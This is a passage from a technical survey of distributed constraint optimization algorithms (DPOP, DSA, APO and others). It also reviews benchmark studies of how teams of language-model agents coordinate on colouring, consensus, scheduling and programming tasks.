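In *A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization*, Petcu and Faltings argued that search is poorly suited to networks because an agent must send at least one message every time it changes its value, and the number of changes can grow exponentially. Their algorithm, DPOP, uses the same kind of tree but makes only one pass up and one pass down.

On the way up, each agent sends the agent above it a table of the best result its part of the tree can achieve for every relevant combination of values higher up. In the example, C's cost depends on both A and B, so it sends B this table:

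| | B red | B green |
|---|---|---|
| A red | 0 | 1 |
| A green | 1 | 0 |

B adds its own cost with A to the cost C reported. If A is red, B can be red at a cost of 5 + 0 or green at a cost of 0 + 1, so the lowest cost is 1. The lowest cost is also 1 if A is green. B sends A these two numbers, and A picks red. A tells B its choice, and B looks up its best color, green. B then tells C both choices, and C picks red. Once the agents have built the tree, this takes four messages.

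The number of messages in DPOP grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, but the tables can become enormous. A table has one dimension for every higher agent whose value matters to the part of the tree below. If each agent has 50 candidate values, as in the NTT experiment, a table over five agents has more than 300 million entries. DPOP therefore suits networks whose links form few overlapping loops. In a single ring of any length, no table needs more than two dimensions, whereas a backtracking search may take time exponential in the number of agents.

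Petcu and Faltings tested DPOP on a problem of assigning three sensors to each target. Earlier researchers had used weak-commitment search on networks of 100 sensors, where problems became intractable beyond 18 targets. DPOP found the best assignment with 400 sensors and up to 40 targets. If a table is too large to send, an agent can request it in pieces, which takes more messages, or the agents can send only upper and lower bounds and give up exactness.

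### Fast methods without a general guarantee

The distributed stochastic algorithm (DSA) is much simpler. Each agent repeatedly looks at its neighbours' values, finds its best response, and switches to it with a certain probability. The randomness makes neighbours unlikely to keep swapping colours in step. Maximum gain message (MGM) is a similar method in which neighbours first compare their possible gains, as in breakout but without the weights.

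These agents can settle on a poor answer. Modi and colleagues illustrate DCOPs with a cost table in which a pair of linked agents has a cost of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if they differ, and 0 if both choose 1. Suppose three mutually linked agents all choose 0, for a total cost of 3. The total rises to 5 if one agent switches and to 4 if two do, and it falls to 0 only if all three do. Because switching alone raises the total, no agent using DSA has a reason to switch.

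Few fast methods guarantee the quality of their answers. Kiekintveld, Yin and colleagues (2010) name k-size optimality as an exception in *Asynchronous Algorithms for Approximate Distributed Constraint Optimization with Quality Bounds*. Its guarantee depends on the size of the group that would have to change together to improve the result. In the example, a solution that no pair can improve may still be the bad one.

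DSA remains hard to beat. In *Distributed Constraint Optimization via Online Learning and Iterative Pricing*, Zilberstein, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2026) adapted regret matching, a method from game theory. Each agent keeps a running total of how much better it would have done with each of its other values, then picks among the values with positive totals, with probability proportional to the total. If the totals are 6 for green and 2 for blue, it picks green three times in four. On 60 colouring problems with 10 to 100 agents, the new methods matched or beat the established fast ones except DSA.

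### Gathering part of the problem in one place

Asynchronous partial overlay (APO) is a compromise between a leader that knows everything and agents that know only their own part of the problem. An agent that has a conflict can act as a mediator, collecting a small, relevant part of the problem from its neighbours, solving it and proposing new values. On the four-region map where B and C are both stuck on blue, B could collect the colours and borders of the other three regions and see at once that A and D have to match. Mediators' parts of the problem overlap, and a mediator enlarges its part when it finds conflicts further away. Mailler and Lesser's *Asynchronous Partial Overlay* presents the algorithm as complete. OptAPO applies the same idea to DCOPs.

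The proof that APO always finishes relied on this enlargement. If a mediator's part keeps growing, it eventually covers the whole problem, and the mediator can solve it alone. But Grinshpoun and Meisels (2008), in *Completeness and Performance of the APO Algorithm*, showed that in some situations the parts don't grow as expected, so the algorithm may never terminate. They identified the steps responsible and published a corrected version, CompAPO, with formal proofs, and an optimization version, CompOptAPO. The corrected version kept the general idea of mediation, but the original guarantee had been based on a faulty proof for several years.

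*Dynamic Conflict Clustering with lightweight Learning and Strategic Repair* (Moghaddas and Caraffini, 2026) limits what the central agent does. It groups the agents that are currently breaking constraints into clusters and leaves the others alone. The agent with the fewest conflicts in a cluster becomes its leader and asks the one with the most conflicts to propose a better value. That agent works out the proposal itself, and the leader checks whether it would cause a conflict with a neighbouring cluster. If so, the leader puts the proposal aside until that cluster changes, or asks the cluster to merge.

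After two failures in a row, a cluster restarts with new values. It generates 25 candidates, avoids combinations that recently failed, and favours candidates that have few conflicts and differ from its current values. The failed combinations it remembers work like short-term nogoods, except that no agent has proved them impossible. Like breakout, the algorithm is incomplete.

Moghaddas and Caraffini ran 72 solvable colouring problems with 20 to 100 agents. The new algorithm solved 44, compared with 27 when it restarted at random and an average of about 26 for DSA. Its clusters contained fewer than five agents on average. The algorithm sent far fewer messages than DSA, although Moghaddas and Caraffini caution that the programs count messages differently. With 100 agents, it solved half of the sparsest problems and none of the denser ones.

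The comparison with the other baselines is weaker. A version of breakout solved under 4 percent of the problems, but it had only 10 seconds per problem and completed about 28 cycles on the sparse networks of 100 agents. Yokoo and Hirayama had found that breakout needed about 150 cycles for sparse problems with 90 agents, and that weak-commitment search solved every sparse problem with 90 and 120 agents. The problems differ and a cycle is not the same unit in both studies, but a test against weak-commitment search would have been informative.

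### What the agents reveal

Yokoo and Hirayama's experiments measure success rates and cycles, but not how much the agents learn about each other. The three-agent example shows that distributing a problem doesn't by itself keep costs private. In DPOP, C tells B that its lowest possible cost is 1 if A is red and B is green. B knows that sharing a colour with C would cost 3, so the 1 must be the exact cost of A and C sharing a colour, a constraint that doesn't involve B.

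In ADOPT, C's first report to B contains the same number. In breakout, an agent tells its neighbours the total weight of its broken constraints, so a neighbour can tell whether that agent also conflicts with somebody else. A mediator in APO learns about other agents' constraints directly. DSA reveals the least in each message, since agents announce only their values, though a long series of announcements may reveal an agent's preferences.

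If the agents had sent everything to a trusted fourth party, that party would have learned all three costs, but B would have learned nothing about A and C. So whether a distributed algorithm protects privacy better than a leader depends on whom the agents want to keep their information from.

### Agents with large problems of their own

So far each agent has had one variable, but a real agent often has a complicated problem of its own. Yokoo and Hirayama describe two simple ways to handle this. The agent can list every solution to its own problem and treat the list as the values of one variable, which is impossible if the list is too long. Or it can act as several agents with one variable each, which wastes effort because it handles its internal choices as if they required messages between agents. A better version of weak-commitment search lets an agent settle its own variables first, starting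 with the highest priority, and send messages only when it has found consistent values for them.

Satellites that photograph the Earth are an extreme case, because each has to plan how it turns its camera, stores images and sends them down, and many satellites can see the same place. Zilberstein and colleagues use a DCOP to decide which satellite gets which request, and each satellite then works out which of its requests it can fit in.

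If the satellite can't fit them all, the DCOP has to be adjusted. One method is to add a rule forbidding that set of requests, but the rule doesn't cover the same set with one request swapped, which the satellite may be just as unable to fit. The new method uses prices. Suppose each completed request is worth 1, and each failure to fit a request on a satellite raises its price there by 0.2. If satellite 7 couldn't fit a request, assigning it there again counts for only 0.8 in the DCOP, while assigning it to another satellite still counts for 1. If satellite 7 gets the request again anyway, its own scheduler gives the request a weight of 1.2, so it takes precedence over requests that haven't failed there.

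Tuomas Sandholm, whose 1993 system had haulage centres trade deliveries, co-wrote the paper. Both systems divide the work globally while each agent plans its own share. In the haulage system a price was a payment between companies, but in the newer one it only guides the next assignment.

Zilberstein and colleagues simulated 60 satellites over six hours, with requests to photograph 634 large cities.

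| Method | Requests completed | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method that splits the problem by geography | 87.0% | 84,180 |
| Forbidding failed sets | 86.7% | 696,087 |
| Prices | 99.2% | 1,331,750 |

Because no schedule can complete more than 100 percent of the requests, the price method must be within a percentage point of the best possible schedule. It sent about 16 times as many messages as the earlier method, so the choice between them depends on how much the satellites can communicate. The researchers hope to use the algorithms on a NASA mission, with flight tests in 2027.

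### Changing problems and uncertain worlds

New requests can arrive while the satellites are working. *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations*, also published in 2026, treats this as a series of DCOPs and points out that solving each one perfectly doesn't necessarily give the best result overall. Suppose satellites P and Q can both photograph a volcano in the morning, and each has room for one image. Assigning either one solves the morning's problem perfectly. But if a request that only P can meet arrives in the afternoon, the satellites can complete both requests only if Q photographed the volcano. An algorithm that knew all the requests in advance could combine the series into one large DCOP, but real satellites don't know what will be requested later.

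Uncertainty makes the problem harder still. Decision theorists model the uncertain version as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At each step, every agent acts, the world changes partly by chance, and each agent gets its own incomplete observation. The agents share one reward. To plan in advance, they have to decide what each agent will do after every series of observations it might make.

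The number of possible plans grows very fast with the number of times an agent acts. With two possible actions and two possible observations, an agent that acts three times has to prepare for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, so it has 2⁷ = 128 possible plans, and two agents have 16,384 pairs of plans. If each agent acts five times, it has 31 situations to prepare for and about 2 billion possible plans, and there are more than 10¹⁸ pairs.

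DCOPs are NP-hard, but nobody has proved it impossible to solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Theorists have proved this for Dec-POMDPs by showing that they are NEXP-complete, even with two agents and a limited number of steps.

The difficulty comes largely from agents not knowing what the others have seen. If they could share every observation instantly and freely, they could plan as a single decision-maker, which theorists believe is easier, though still hard. The tracking agents of the 1980s had noisy sensors and limited communication, so finding an exact plan for all of them would have been a Dec-POMDP problem.

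## How language-model agents do on distributed constraint problems

The guarantees of asynchronous backtracking and its successors hold only if every agent runs its program exactly. A language-model agent instead receives the problem and writes its messages in natural language. It may know a good algorithm from its training, but nothing makes it use one, and its neighbours may be following a different one. Since 2025, researchers have given such agents graph colouring and related problems to test how well they solve them.

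### Five tasks on a network

*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from five standard problems in distributed computing. Each agent is a copy of the same language model and knows its own name, its neighbours' names, and the number of agents and rounds. In each round, it reads its neighbours' latest messages and writes new ones. After the last round, each agent gives its answer separately.

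The four-region map, on which A, B and C all border one another and D borders B and C, can illustrate the tasks:

- In colouring, neighbours have to choose different colours.
- In matching, agents pair off with neighbours until no two neighbours are both without a partner. B and C could pair up, which leaves A and D alone, since they don't share a border.
- In vertex cover, the agents appoint coordinators so that every border has one on at least one side, and no coordinator is superfluous. B and C would do.
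- In leader election, exactly one agent has to answer that it is the leader.
- In consensus, all agents have to give the same answer, either 0 or 1.

This colouring task is easier than the classical tests with three colours because it allows one more colour than the largest number of neighbours any agent has, which makes four on the map. An agent always has a free colour, whatever its neighbours choose, and never has to send a nogood. The result is legal if each agent waits for its neighbours with earlier names to choose and then takes a free colour. The agents only have to agree on a rule like this and carry it out in time.

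Grötschla and colleagues used 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Some had tight clusters joined by a few long links, some had a few hubs with many neighbours, and some linked points near each other on a plane. For leader election and consensus, the agents had 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the number of links between the two agents furthest apart, which was enough for information from any agent to reach all the others. For the other tasks, they had four, five or six rounds, depending on network size. A run counted as solved only if the whole network got it right. The table gives the fraction of runs solved for some of the ten models.

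| Model | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover | Leader election | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The better models of spring 2025 reliably solved consensus and leader election, but none reliably solved the other three problems. Consensus is a weak test, though, because either answer counts. Agents that all answer 0 by default would pass without sending a message. Copies of one model probably tend towards the same answer, which helps when answers have to match and hurts when neighbours have to differ. Leader election also needs the agents to differ, but they can pass their names along and let the alphabetically first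 agent lead.

In the transcripts, agents commonly failed by settling on a strategy too late to carry it out, or by following one from the start without telling their neighbours what it was. Agents also generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including wrong claims about the shape of the network. An agent in asynchronous backtracking also believes its neighbours, but the program ensures that their messages are true. Some agents did notice that two of their neighbours had chosen the same colour and helped them fix it.

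### Larger networks

Grötschla and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheaper model, on networks of 20 to 100 agents. The fraction of solved runs fell steadily as the networks grew and was close to zero on every task at 100 agents.

The scoring accounts for some of this drop, because a large team can get nearly every link right and still score close to zero. Suppose a network of 100 agents has 200 links, and the agents on each link choose different colours 98 percent of the time, independently of the other links. The chance that all 200 links are right is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 percent.

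Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested 4 to 100 agents on the same tasks. They scored only leader election and consensus as all-or-nothing and gave partial credit on the others. With 100 agents, colouring scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, depending on the shape of the network, but matching scores ranged from 0 to 0.68 even with partial credit.

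In their consensus test, only agents that could all talk to one another agreed consistently, and they took three rounds at every network size. In the sparser networks, groups of agents settled on different answers and never came to agree, although there were enough rounds for a message to cross the network. With 100 agents, the fully connected network used 2.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), against 5.7 to 18.3 million in the sparser networks, where the agents needed more rounds. The border rule saved messages in the tracking network because most agents didn't need most of the results, whereas consensus requires every agent to have all the information.

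### From reading instructions to running the algorithm

In these experiments, the model had to do everything. Mahmud, Benhamou Goldfajn and Zilberstein (2025), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Coordination Using Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, compared agents that leave more or less of the work to it. They used distributed constraint optimization problems (DCOPs). Normally a person has to write the cost of every combination by hand. Here each agent gets an instruction in words, such as which neighbours' colours to avoid and which colours its owner likes best. All three types of agent build on DSA, the simple best-response method:

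- An instruction-following agent runs DSA as ordinary code, but asks a model which colour is best at each step.
- A conversational agent first has its model discuss costs with each neighbour's model. The two exchange and revise a cost table, and ordinary DSA then uses it.
- A simulating agent has its model make every decision, including when to send a message and when to change colour.

In the instruction-following type, two neighbours may rate the same pair of colours differently, and so pursue different goals, if one's owner prefers red and the other's prefers blue. The conversational type addresses this weakness.

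Mahmud and colleagues used ten problems with 10 agents and 23 links, and ten with 50 agents and 120 links. Each agent had four colours, and each run of the models lasted 50 iterations. For comparison, ordinary DSA ran on cost tables that the researchers wrote from the instructions. The table gives average total costs, where lower is better.

| | 10 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction-following | 88.1 | 512.6 |
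| GPT-4o-mini, conversational | 111.5 | 624.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simulating | 89.5 | 521.1 |
| Ordinary DSA with the true costs | 74.9 | 422.5 |
| Random choices | 161.1 | 849.1 |

These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. GPT-4o-mini was the only model that came close to simulating DSA perfectly. It made no mistakes in the first ten iterations, but later only about 65 percent of its decisions were right, perhaps because it had to read a log that grew with every step. The conversational agents did worst at colouring, and Mahmud and colleagues infer that working out a cost table was harder for the models than picking a colour.

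They also trained ModernBERT, a model small enough to run without a graphics processor, on 8,000 decisions that DSA had made for each type of agent. With 50 agents, it achieved costs of about 420, the same as DSA. The training took less than two hours, but the model did badly when a prompt differed much in length or structure from its training examples. The model is useful when the instructions come in words, but when the costs are already in a table, DSA does the same job without training.

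### Showing agents part of an algorithm

If agents fail because they can't settle on a method, giving them one should help. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, using 15 AgentsNet networks of 16 agents each and allowing 2D + 1 rounds for every task. They used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

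The agents saw none, part, or all of a simple algorithm in which an agent commits to a choice once its higher-priority neighbours have committed. One partial version described only the helper functions, in words, for example "if options remain, choose one at random" for proposing a colour. Another gave the same functions as pseudocode, a program-like outline, and a third gave only the main procedure.

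Rachmut and colleagues scored each network as ln(1 + k²), where k is the number of faults. One fault scores 0.69, two score 1.61 and three score 2.30. The table gives the average score for Gemini.

| Guidance | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| Helper functions in words | 0.55 | 0.78 | 2.21 |
| Helper functions in pseudocode | 0.34 | 0.80 | 3.03 |
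| Main procedure in pseudocode | 1.05 | 1.85 | 2.34 |
| Full pseudocode | 0.76 | 2.61 | 3.48 |

Without guidance, a typical network had two or three pairs of neighbours with the same colour. An average of 0.34 would result if about a third of the networks had one such pair and the rest had none. Full pseudocode also improved colouring, but it made matching and vertex cover worse than no guidance at all.

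With 15 networks, the standard error of each average is typically 0.3 to 0.5, so most of the smaller differences in the table could be chance. The improvement in colouring and the harm that full pseudocode did to matching are both much larger than the standard error. Llama agents did better with any kind of guidance but still did worse than Gemini agents. Guidance made almost no difference to Qwen agents.

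Rachmut and colleagues conclude that models do best when guidance conveys the idea of an algorithm and leaves them room to reason. Another possible explanation is that a longer procedure gives a model more steps to get wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the versions that left more room were also shorter.

They also set harder versions of the tasks, in which agents had to look beyond their neighbours to colour the network with only three colours, form as many pairs as possible, or appoint as few coordinators as possible. On the four-region map, pairing B with C satisfies the easy matching task, but the hard one requires two pairs, A with B and C with D. In the easy coordinator task, A, B and D are an acceptable set because each covers a border that the other two don't, but the hard task requires a set of only two, such as B and C.

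For these tasks, some agents received guidance based on distributed depth-first search, a form of backtracking in which agents take turns. Giving agents the full pseudocode cut the error on vertex cover from 2.90 to 1.54, but raised it on matching from 1.24 to 2.37 and made no real difference to three-colouring.

This search could hardly have finished in the time allowed. If 16 agents choose in turn, they need at least 15 handovers even if nobody has to undo a choice, but a network with D = 4 allows only nine rounds, so an agent that followed the pseudocode faithfully would run out of time halfway. Ordinary code running the same search under the same limit didn't reach the best answers either, and some of the Gemini agents beat it. The experiment therefore shows little about whether models can follow a search algorithm. On the easy tasks, ordinary code with the simpler algorithm solved every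 instance.

### Why the agents fail

One explanation is that the models were too weak. In AgentsNet, the overall fraction of solved runs ranged from 0.26 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro under identical rules, so the model clearly matters. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents and found that Qwen3-14B reached a valid agreement more often than the smaller Qwen3-8B. Larger groups did worse, even with no hostile agents present.

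Some failures were formatting errors unrelated to coordination. When Orogat and colleagues had models write plans in a required format, Qwen-7B broke the format on 85 percent of one set of arithmetic questions, while GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 never did. AgentsNet also requires a fixed message format, but there a retry was enough to fix errors.

A model can do a task well alone and still fail at it in a team. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a slice of the data for a computing task, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list. For comparison, it gave all the data to one agent running the same model. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 15 to 49 percent less often with two agents than with one, depending on the kind of task. On the hardest tasks, no team of 50 or more agents succeeded. With DeepSeek-V3.1, answers to the easiest tasks averaged 88 percent on a measure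 that gives partial credit, but only 62 percent were completely right. Liu and colleagues infer that the agents exchanged most of the information they needed but failed to combine it.

Another explanation is that the agents had too few rounds. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers, a resource-sharing puzzle in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. A run counted as deadlocked if this happened or if the agents had not all eaten enough after 30 steps.

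When the agents acted at the same time without exchanging messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90 percent of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55 percent and GPT-5.2 in 25 percent. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in only 13 percent. With one exchange of messages before each action, Gemini still deadlocked in 87 percent of runs, but with three exchanges it did not deadlock in any of 20 runs.

A rule in the prompt worked just as well. Even-numbered agents had to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents for the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork, so one of them gets nothing, which leaves another fork free for somebody to complete a pair. With this rule and no messages, Gemini again had no deadlocks.

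Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines the outcome. They show this for Gemini, but the five models' rates differ greatly without messages, so capability matters at least when the protocol doesn't help.

Extra rounds don't always help, however. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Waggle* that ordinary teams of 64 agents succeeded on Silo-Bench about 15 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for their own method, and that more interaction didn't close the gap. And in Rachmut's easy tasks, the limit was generous enough for ordinary code to solve everything.

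Every copy of the code starts with the same rule, whereas language-model agents have to spend their first rounds agreeing on one, and the AgentsNet transcripts show that they often finish too late. This would explain why three rounds of talk had the same effect on the philosophers as a one-paragraph rule, and why a few helper functions improved colouring so much. If so, a limit on rounds is partly a limit on how long agents can spend agreeing on a method.

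The remaining possibility is that models can't follow a protocol reliably. GPT-4o-mini's decline after ten iterations and the harm from full pseudocode both suggest this. *DPBench* provides weaker evidence. During three rounds of discussion, Gemini agents did what they had announced 76 percent of the time, though that was often enough to avoid deadlock.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) examines agents that have to agree although some of them are faulty. In classical theory, if B agents are faulty, a suitable algorithm exists when there are at least 3B + 1 agents in total, so a group of four can tolerate one faulty agent. Language-model agents failed to agree even when they were well within that limit. The theory guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists, and nothing ensured that the agents were running one.

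The evidence for a limit is strongest for long procedures and for models up to about 2025. The same models could follow a short rule specifying what each agent should do in its own position.

### Models of late 2026

Apparently no one has yet published AgentsNet results for the strongest models of late 2026. Results for single models suggest that the older AgentsNet scores are out of date. An appendix to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were given 200 hard sudokus, 200 mazes and 200 puzzles of a sudoku variant called Snowflake, and solved none of them. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time, in under a minute each. The change is large, though the two tests aren't strictly comparable because the Snowflake puzzles came from different versions of the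 generator.

Each of those models saw the whole puzzle. A 16-agent colouring problem is small compared with a hard sudoku, so a late-2026 model with all the data would presumably solve it at once. But as the comparison in *Silo-Bench* shows, that doesn't mean 16 copies could solve it if each saw only its neighbours.

*DecArena*, a benchmark from November 2026 (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues), suggests that some of the difficulty remains. The benchmark divides more than 100,000 software tools among agents, and each tool works only for its owner. One agent receives a task that names the tools it needs, and it can find their owners only by asking neighbours, who may ask theirs. Recent models struggled to find distant tools, and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't reliably fix this. A system that gave agents explicit help with routing requests raised their success substantially. The task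 resembles the connection problem that Smith's Contract Net addressed, except that no agent can broadcast a request to all the others.

### Running an algorithm, writing one, or stating the constraints

If the variables, values and constraints are already explicit, ordinary code should run the algorithm. Sixteen agents that exchange messages for nine rounds need 144 model calls, and their solution may still contain clashes that a few lines of code would have avoided.

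A model that runs the algorithm itself could be useful when something happens that the program doesn't handle. In asynchronous backtracking, for example, a model that reads its own log might notice the endless repetition that a lost message can cause, and ask the silent agent for its value. Mahmud and colleagues cite missing messages and changing constraints as reasons to have agents simulate the algorithm, but they didn't test either. A programmer can also handle lost messages by having agents resend their values from time to time.

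Writing the algorithm is a better use of a model when the problem is well defined but no suitable program exists. People can test the program on small cases before anyone depends on it. For example, every colouring that a three-colouring program produces for the four-region map should be one of the six legal ones. The program also follows the same rules in the hundredth round as in the first, unlike GPT-4o-mini. But the agents need compatible programs, so one agent or person has to write them and hand them out, which brings back a central designer, though only before the work begins.

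Many real problems start as requests in words, and the hard part is stating the constraints. *CP-Agent* (2025) describes a system that does this with a single model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model writes the constraints as a program, runs a solver, reads the output and corrects the program.

The solver's feedback exposes constraints that contradict each other or don't run, but not a misreading of the request. Suppose someone writes, "I'd rather not meet on Friday." If the model makes this a strict rule and Friday is the only day when everyone else is free, the solver will correctly report that no meeting is possible. If the model leaves it out, the solver may choose Friday even when Tuesday would suit everyone else just as well. The model should encode the preference as a cost, as in a DCOP, though somebody still has to decide how large. Soundness and completeness apply only to the constraints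 as written, so the person who made the request should be able to check those constraints.

Models can also propose changes while code decides which ones to combine. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) tests this with five agents running GPT-6 Luna, each proposing a change to one part of a piece of work. The parts form a ring, and changes to neighbouring parts may interfere. The code colours the ring with three colours so that neighbours differ, which lets it combine all changes of one colour. If the separate gains add up to S, the changes of the best colour together gain at least S/3.

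Another rule does better by choosing the best of all pairs of parts that aren't neighbours. There are five such pairs, and each part belongs to two of them, so the pairs' gains add up to 2S and the best pair gains at least 2S/5. Suppose the gains around the ring are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 5, so S is 10. If parts 1 and 3 share one colour, parts 2 and 4 share another, and part 5 has its own, the best colour gains 5. The best pair, part 5 with either part 2 or part 3, gains 6.

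Both guarantees assume that the ring includes every dependency. If two parts affected each other but weren't linked, the code could combine conflicting changes, much as the area contractors on the border duplicated their work. The researchers therefore audited whether the gains from combined changes added up, and every audit passed.

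## What coordination costs language-model teams

Colouring problems test whether agents can coordinate at all. People usually use language-model teams to write programs or answer questions, which a single agent could often do alone, so a team has to do better by enough to justify its messages. Classical researchers seldom compared teams with single agents and mostly tested one kind of team against another. Since late 2025, several studies have compared working teams with single agents or varied how the teams coordinate.

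### The limit on speed

More agents speed up only the parts of a job that agents can do at the same time. Gene Amdahl put this into a formula in 1967 for computers with several processors. If p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of agents, the greatest possible speedup is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Suppose one agent needs 100 minutes to write a program, and a team could split 90 of those minutes of work. Five agents would need 10 + 90/5 = 28 minutes, a speedup of about 3.6. A thousand agents would still need just over 10 minutes, because the other 10 minutes of work can't be split, so no team can be more than ten times as fast as one agent. Similarly, in Durfee's Tower of Hanoi calculation, nine agents finish only 4.3 times as fast as one because most of them have nothing to do while the partial solutions are combined.

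Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law on teams of one to five agents. All the agents in a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team wrote twenty short Python functions for a maths library, an analysis of sales data or a program that draws vector graphics. Some functions formed a chain, each using the one before it, and the rest were independent.

| Task | Functions in the chain | Independent functions | Amdahl's limit, five agents | Limit if others work during the chain |
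|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

The last column assumes that every function takes equally long. Amdahl's law also assumes that nothing else happens during the serial part, so its limit is somewhat too strict for these tasks, where four agents can write independent functions while the fifth works through the chain.

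In one experiment, a script assigned all the functions before work began. It sorted them by dependency, gave the whole chain of dependent functions to one agent and assigned the others in turn. Speedup followed the order Amdahl's law predicts, with the largest gains on the highly parallel tasks and almost none on the highly serial ones. Overall speedup on the highly parallel tasks was about 2.19, significantly below Amdahl's limit and further below what the tasks allowed. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of this gap. The Claude teams didn't fall significantly short of the limit.

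### Assigned work and chosen work

In the other experiment, agents chose functions from a shared list and sent each other messages. Across all tasks and team sizes, their median speedup was 0.88, compared with 1.36 for teams with assigned work. A speedup of 0.88 means the team took about 14 percent longer than one agent. Teams that chose their own work had a median of 19 failed tests per run, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work.

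These figures probably make the self-organizing teams look better than they were. Mieczkowski and colleagues stopped runs that went on too long, repeated them up to twice, and left out those that still didn't finish. Only self-organizing teams ran over the limit, and they needed 91 repeats, 60 of them with GPT-5.2.

The agents edited the same file at the same time, rewrote files that a teammate had already written, or started on a function before the functions it depended on existed. In the first round of one Gemini run, all three agents claimed the same number-formatting function, and one planned to round to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. The Gemini agents had a message channel but, unlike Decker and Lesser's agents, no rule for withdrawing from duplicated work. Durfee and colleagues warned about this arrangement in 1989.

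Agents with nothing to do also used tokens. An idle agent in the Contract Net can wait, but these agents replied in every round. In one Gemini run on a mixed task, 45 percent of the replies contributed nothing. One agent wrote, "I'll stand by and cheer them on." A Claude agent sent the same message thirteen rounds in a row, saying it was still blocked. On highly serial tasks, even teams with assigned work used, on average, 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent for a speedup of 1.13. In self-organizing teams, token use grew with the number of agents but speedup did not.

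Choosing their own work helped agents make up for slow teammates. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how much longer the slowest agent in each round took than the average. The median gap was 2.64 seconds with assigned work and 1.42 seconds when agents could pick up whatever was unfinished. Assigned teams lost more time on mixed and serial tasks, where one delay holds up everything after it. In these runs, though, this drawback of fixed plans was much smaller than the losses from agents getting in each other's way.

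The comparison contradicts the early case against a central coordinator less than it first appears to, because the script was an unusually good coordinator. It had complete information about the dependencies, took no time to plan and sent no further messages, so it could not become a bottleneck or a point of failure. It resembles the central scheduler that outperformed Decker and Lesser's agents on small problems. The experiment is good evidence for dividing work in advance when the dependencies are known, but little evidence of how well a language model would do as the leader.

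### When one agent is enough

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did use language models as leaders. They gave every arrangement the same instructions, tools and computing budget, and varied only the model and the way the agents worked together. One agent worked alone, or three agents worked in one of these ways:

- separately, with a program joining their answers together without checking them;
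- under a leader, a fourth agent that divided the work, checked the results and combined them;
- as equals, in three rounds of debate;
- under a leader, with some direct messages between the workers as well.

They tried these on six sets of tasks with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the share of tasks that one agent solved and the relative change with a team, averaged over the models.

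| Tasks | One agent | Team under a leader | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 0.318 | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 0.629 | −1.2% | −11% |
| Repairing real software | 0.522 | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line jobs | 0.344 | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 0.568 | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The financial questions were easy to divide. One worker could read the company's official filings, another could read the news about regulation, and a third could assess the effect on operations. The leader then combined their findings. Separate agents that never exchanged information still achieved about 70 percent of the gain, so most of it came from examining more material.

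The Minecraft tasks needed few steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in the grid and crafted the wall. The leader split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, but only crafting needed an agent. These results fit Davis and Smith's advice to contract out only large subtasks, and Smith's view that subtasks should be nearly independent.

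Because the budget was fixed, the time an agent spent on messages left it less time for thinking. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team under a leader 27.7, and a team with both a leader and direct messages 44.3. Averaged over all the tasks, teams under a leader solved 46.3 percent, debating teams 47.7 percent and single agents 46.6 percent. A leader with three workers was therefore not a serious bottleneck, but it had no general advantage over a debate among equals.

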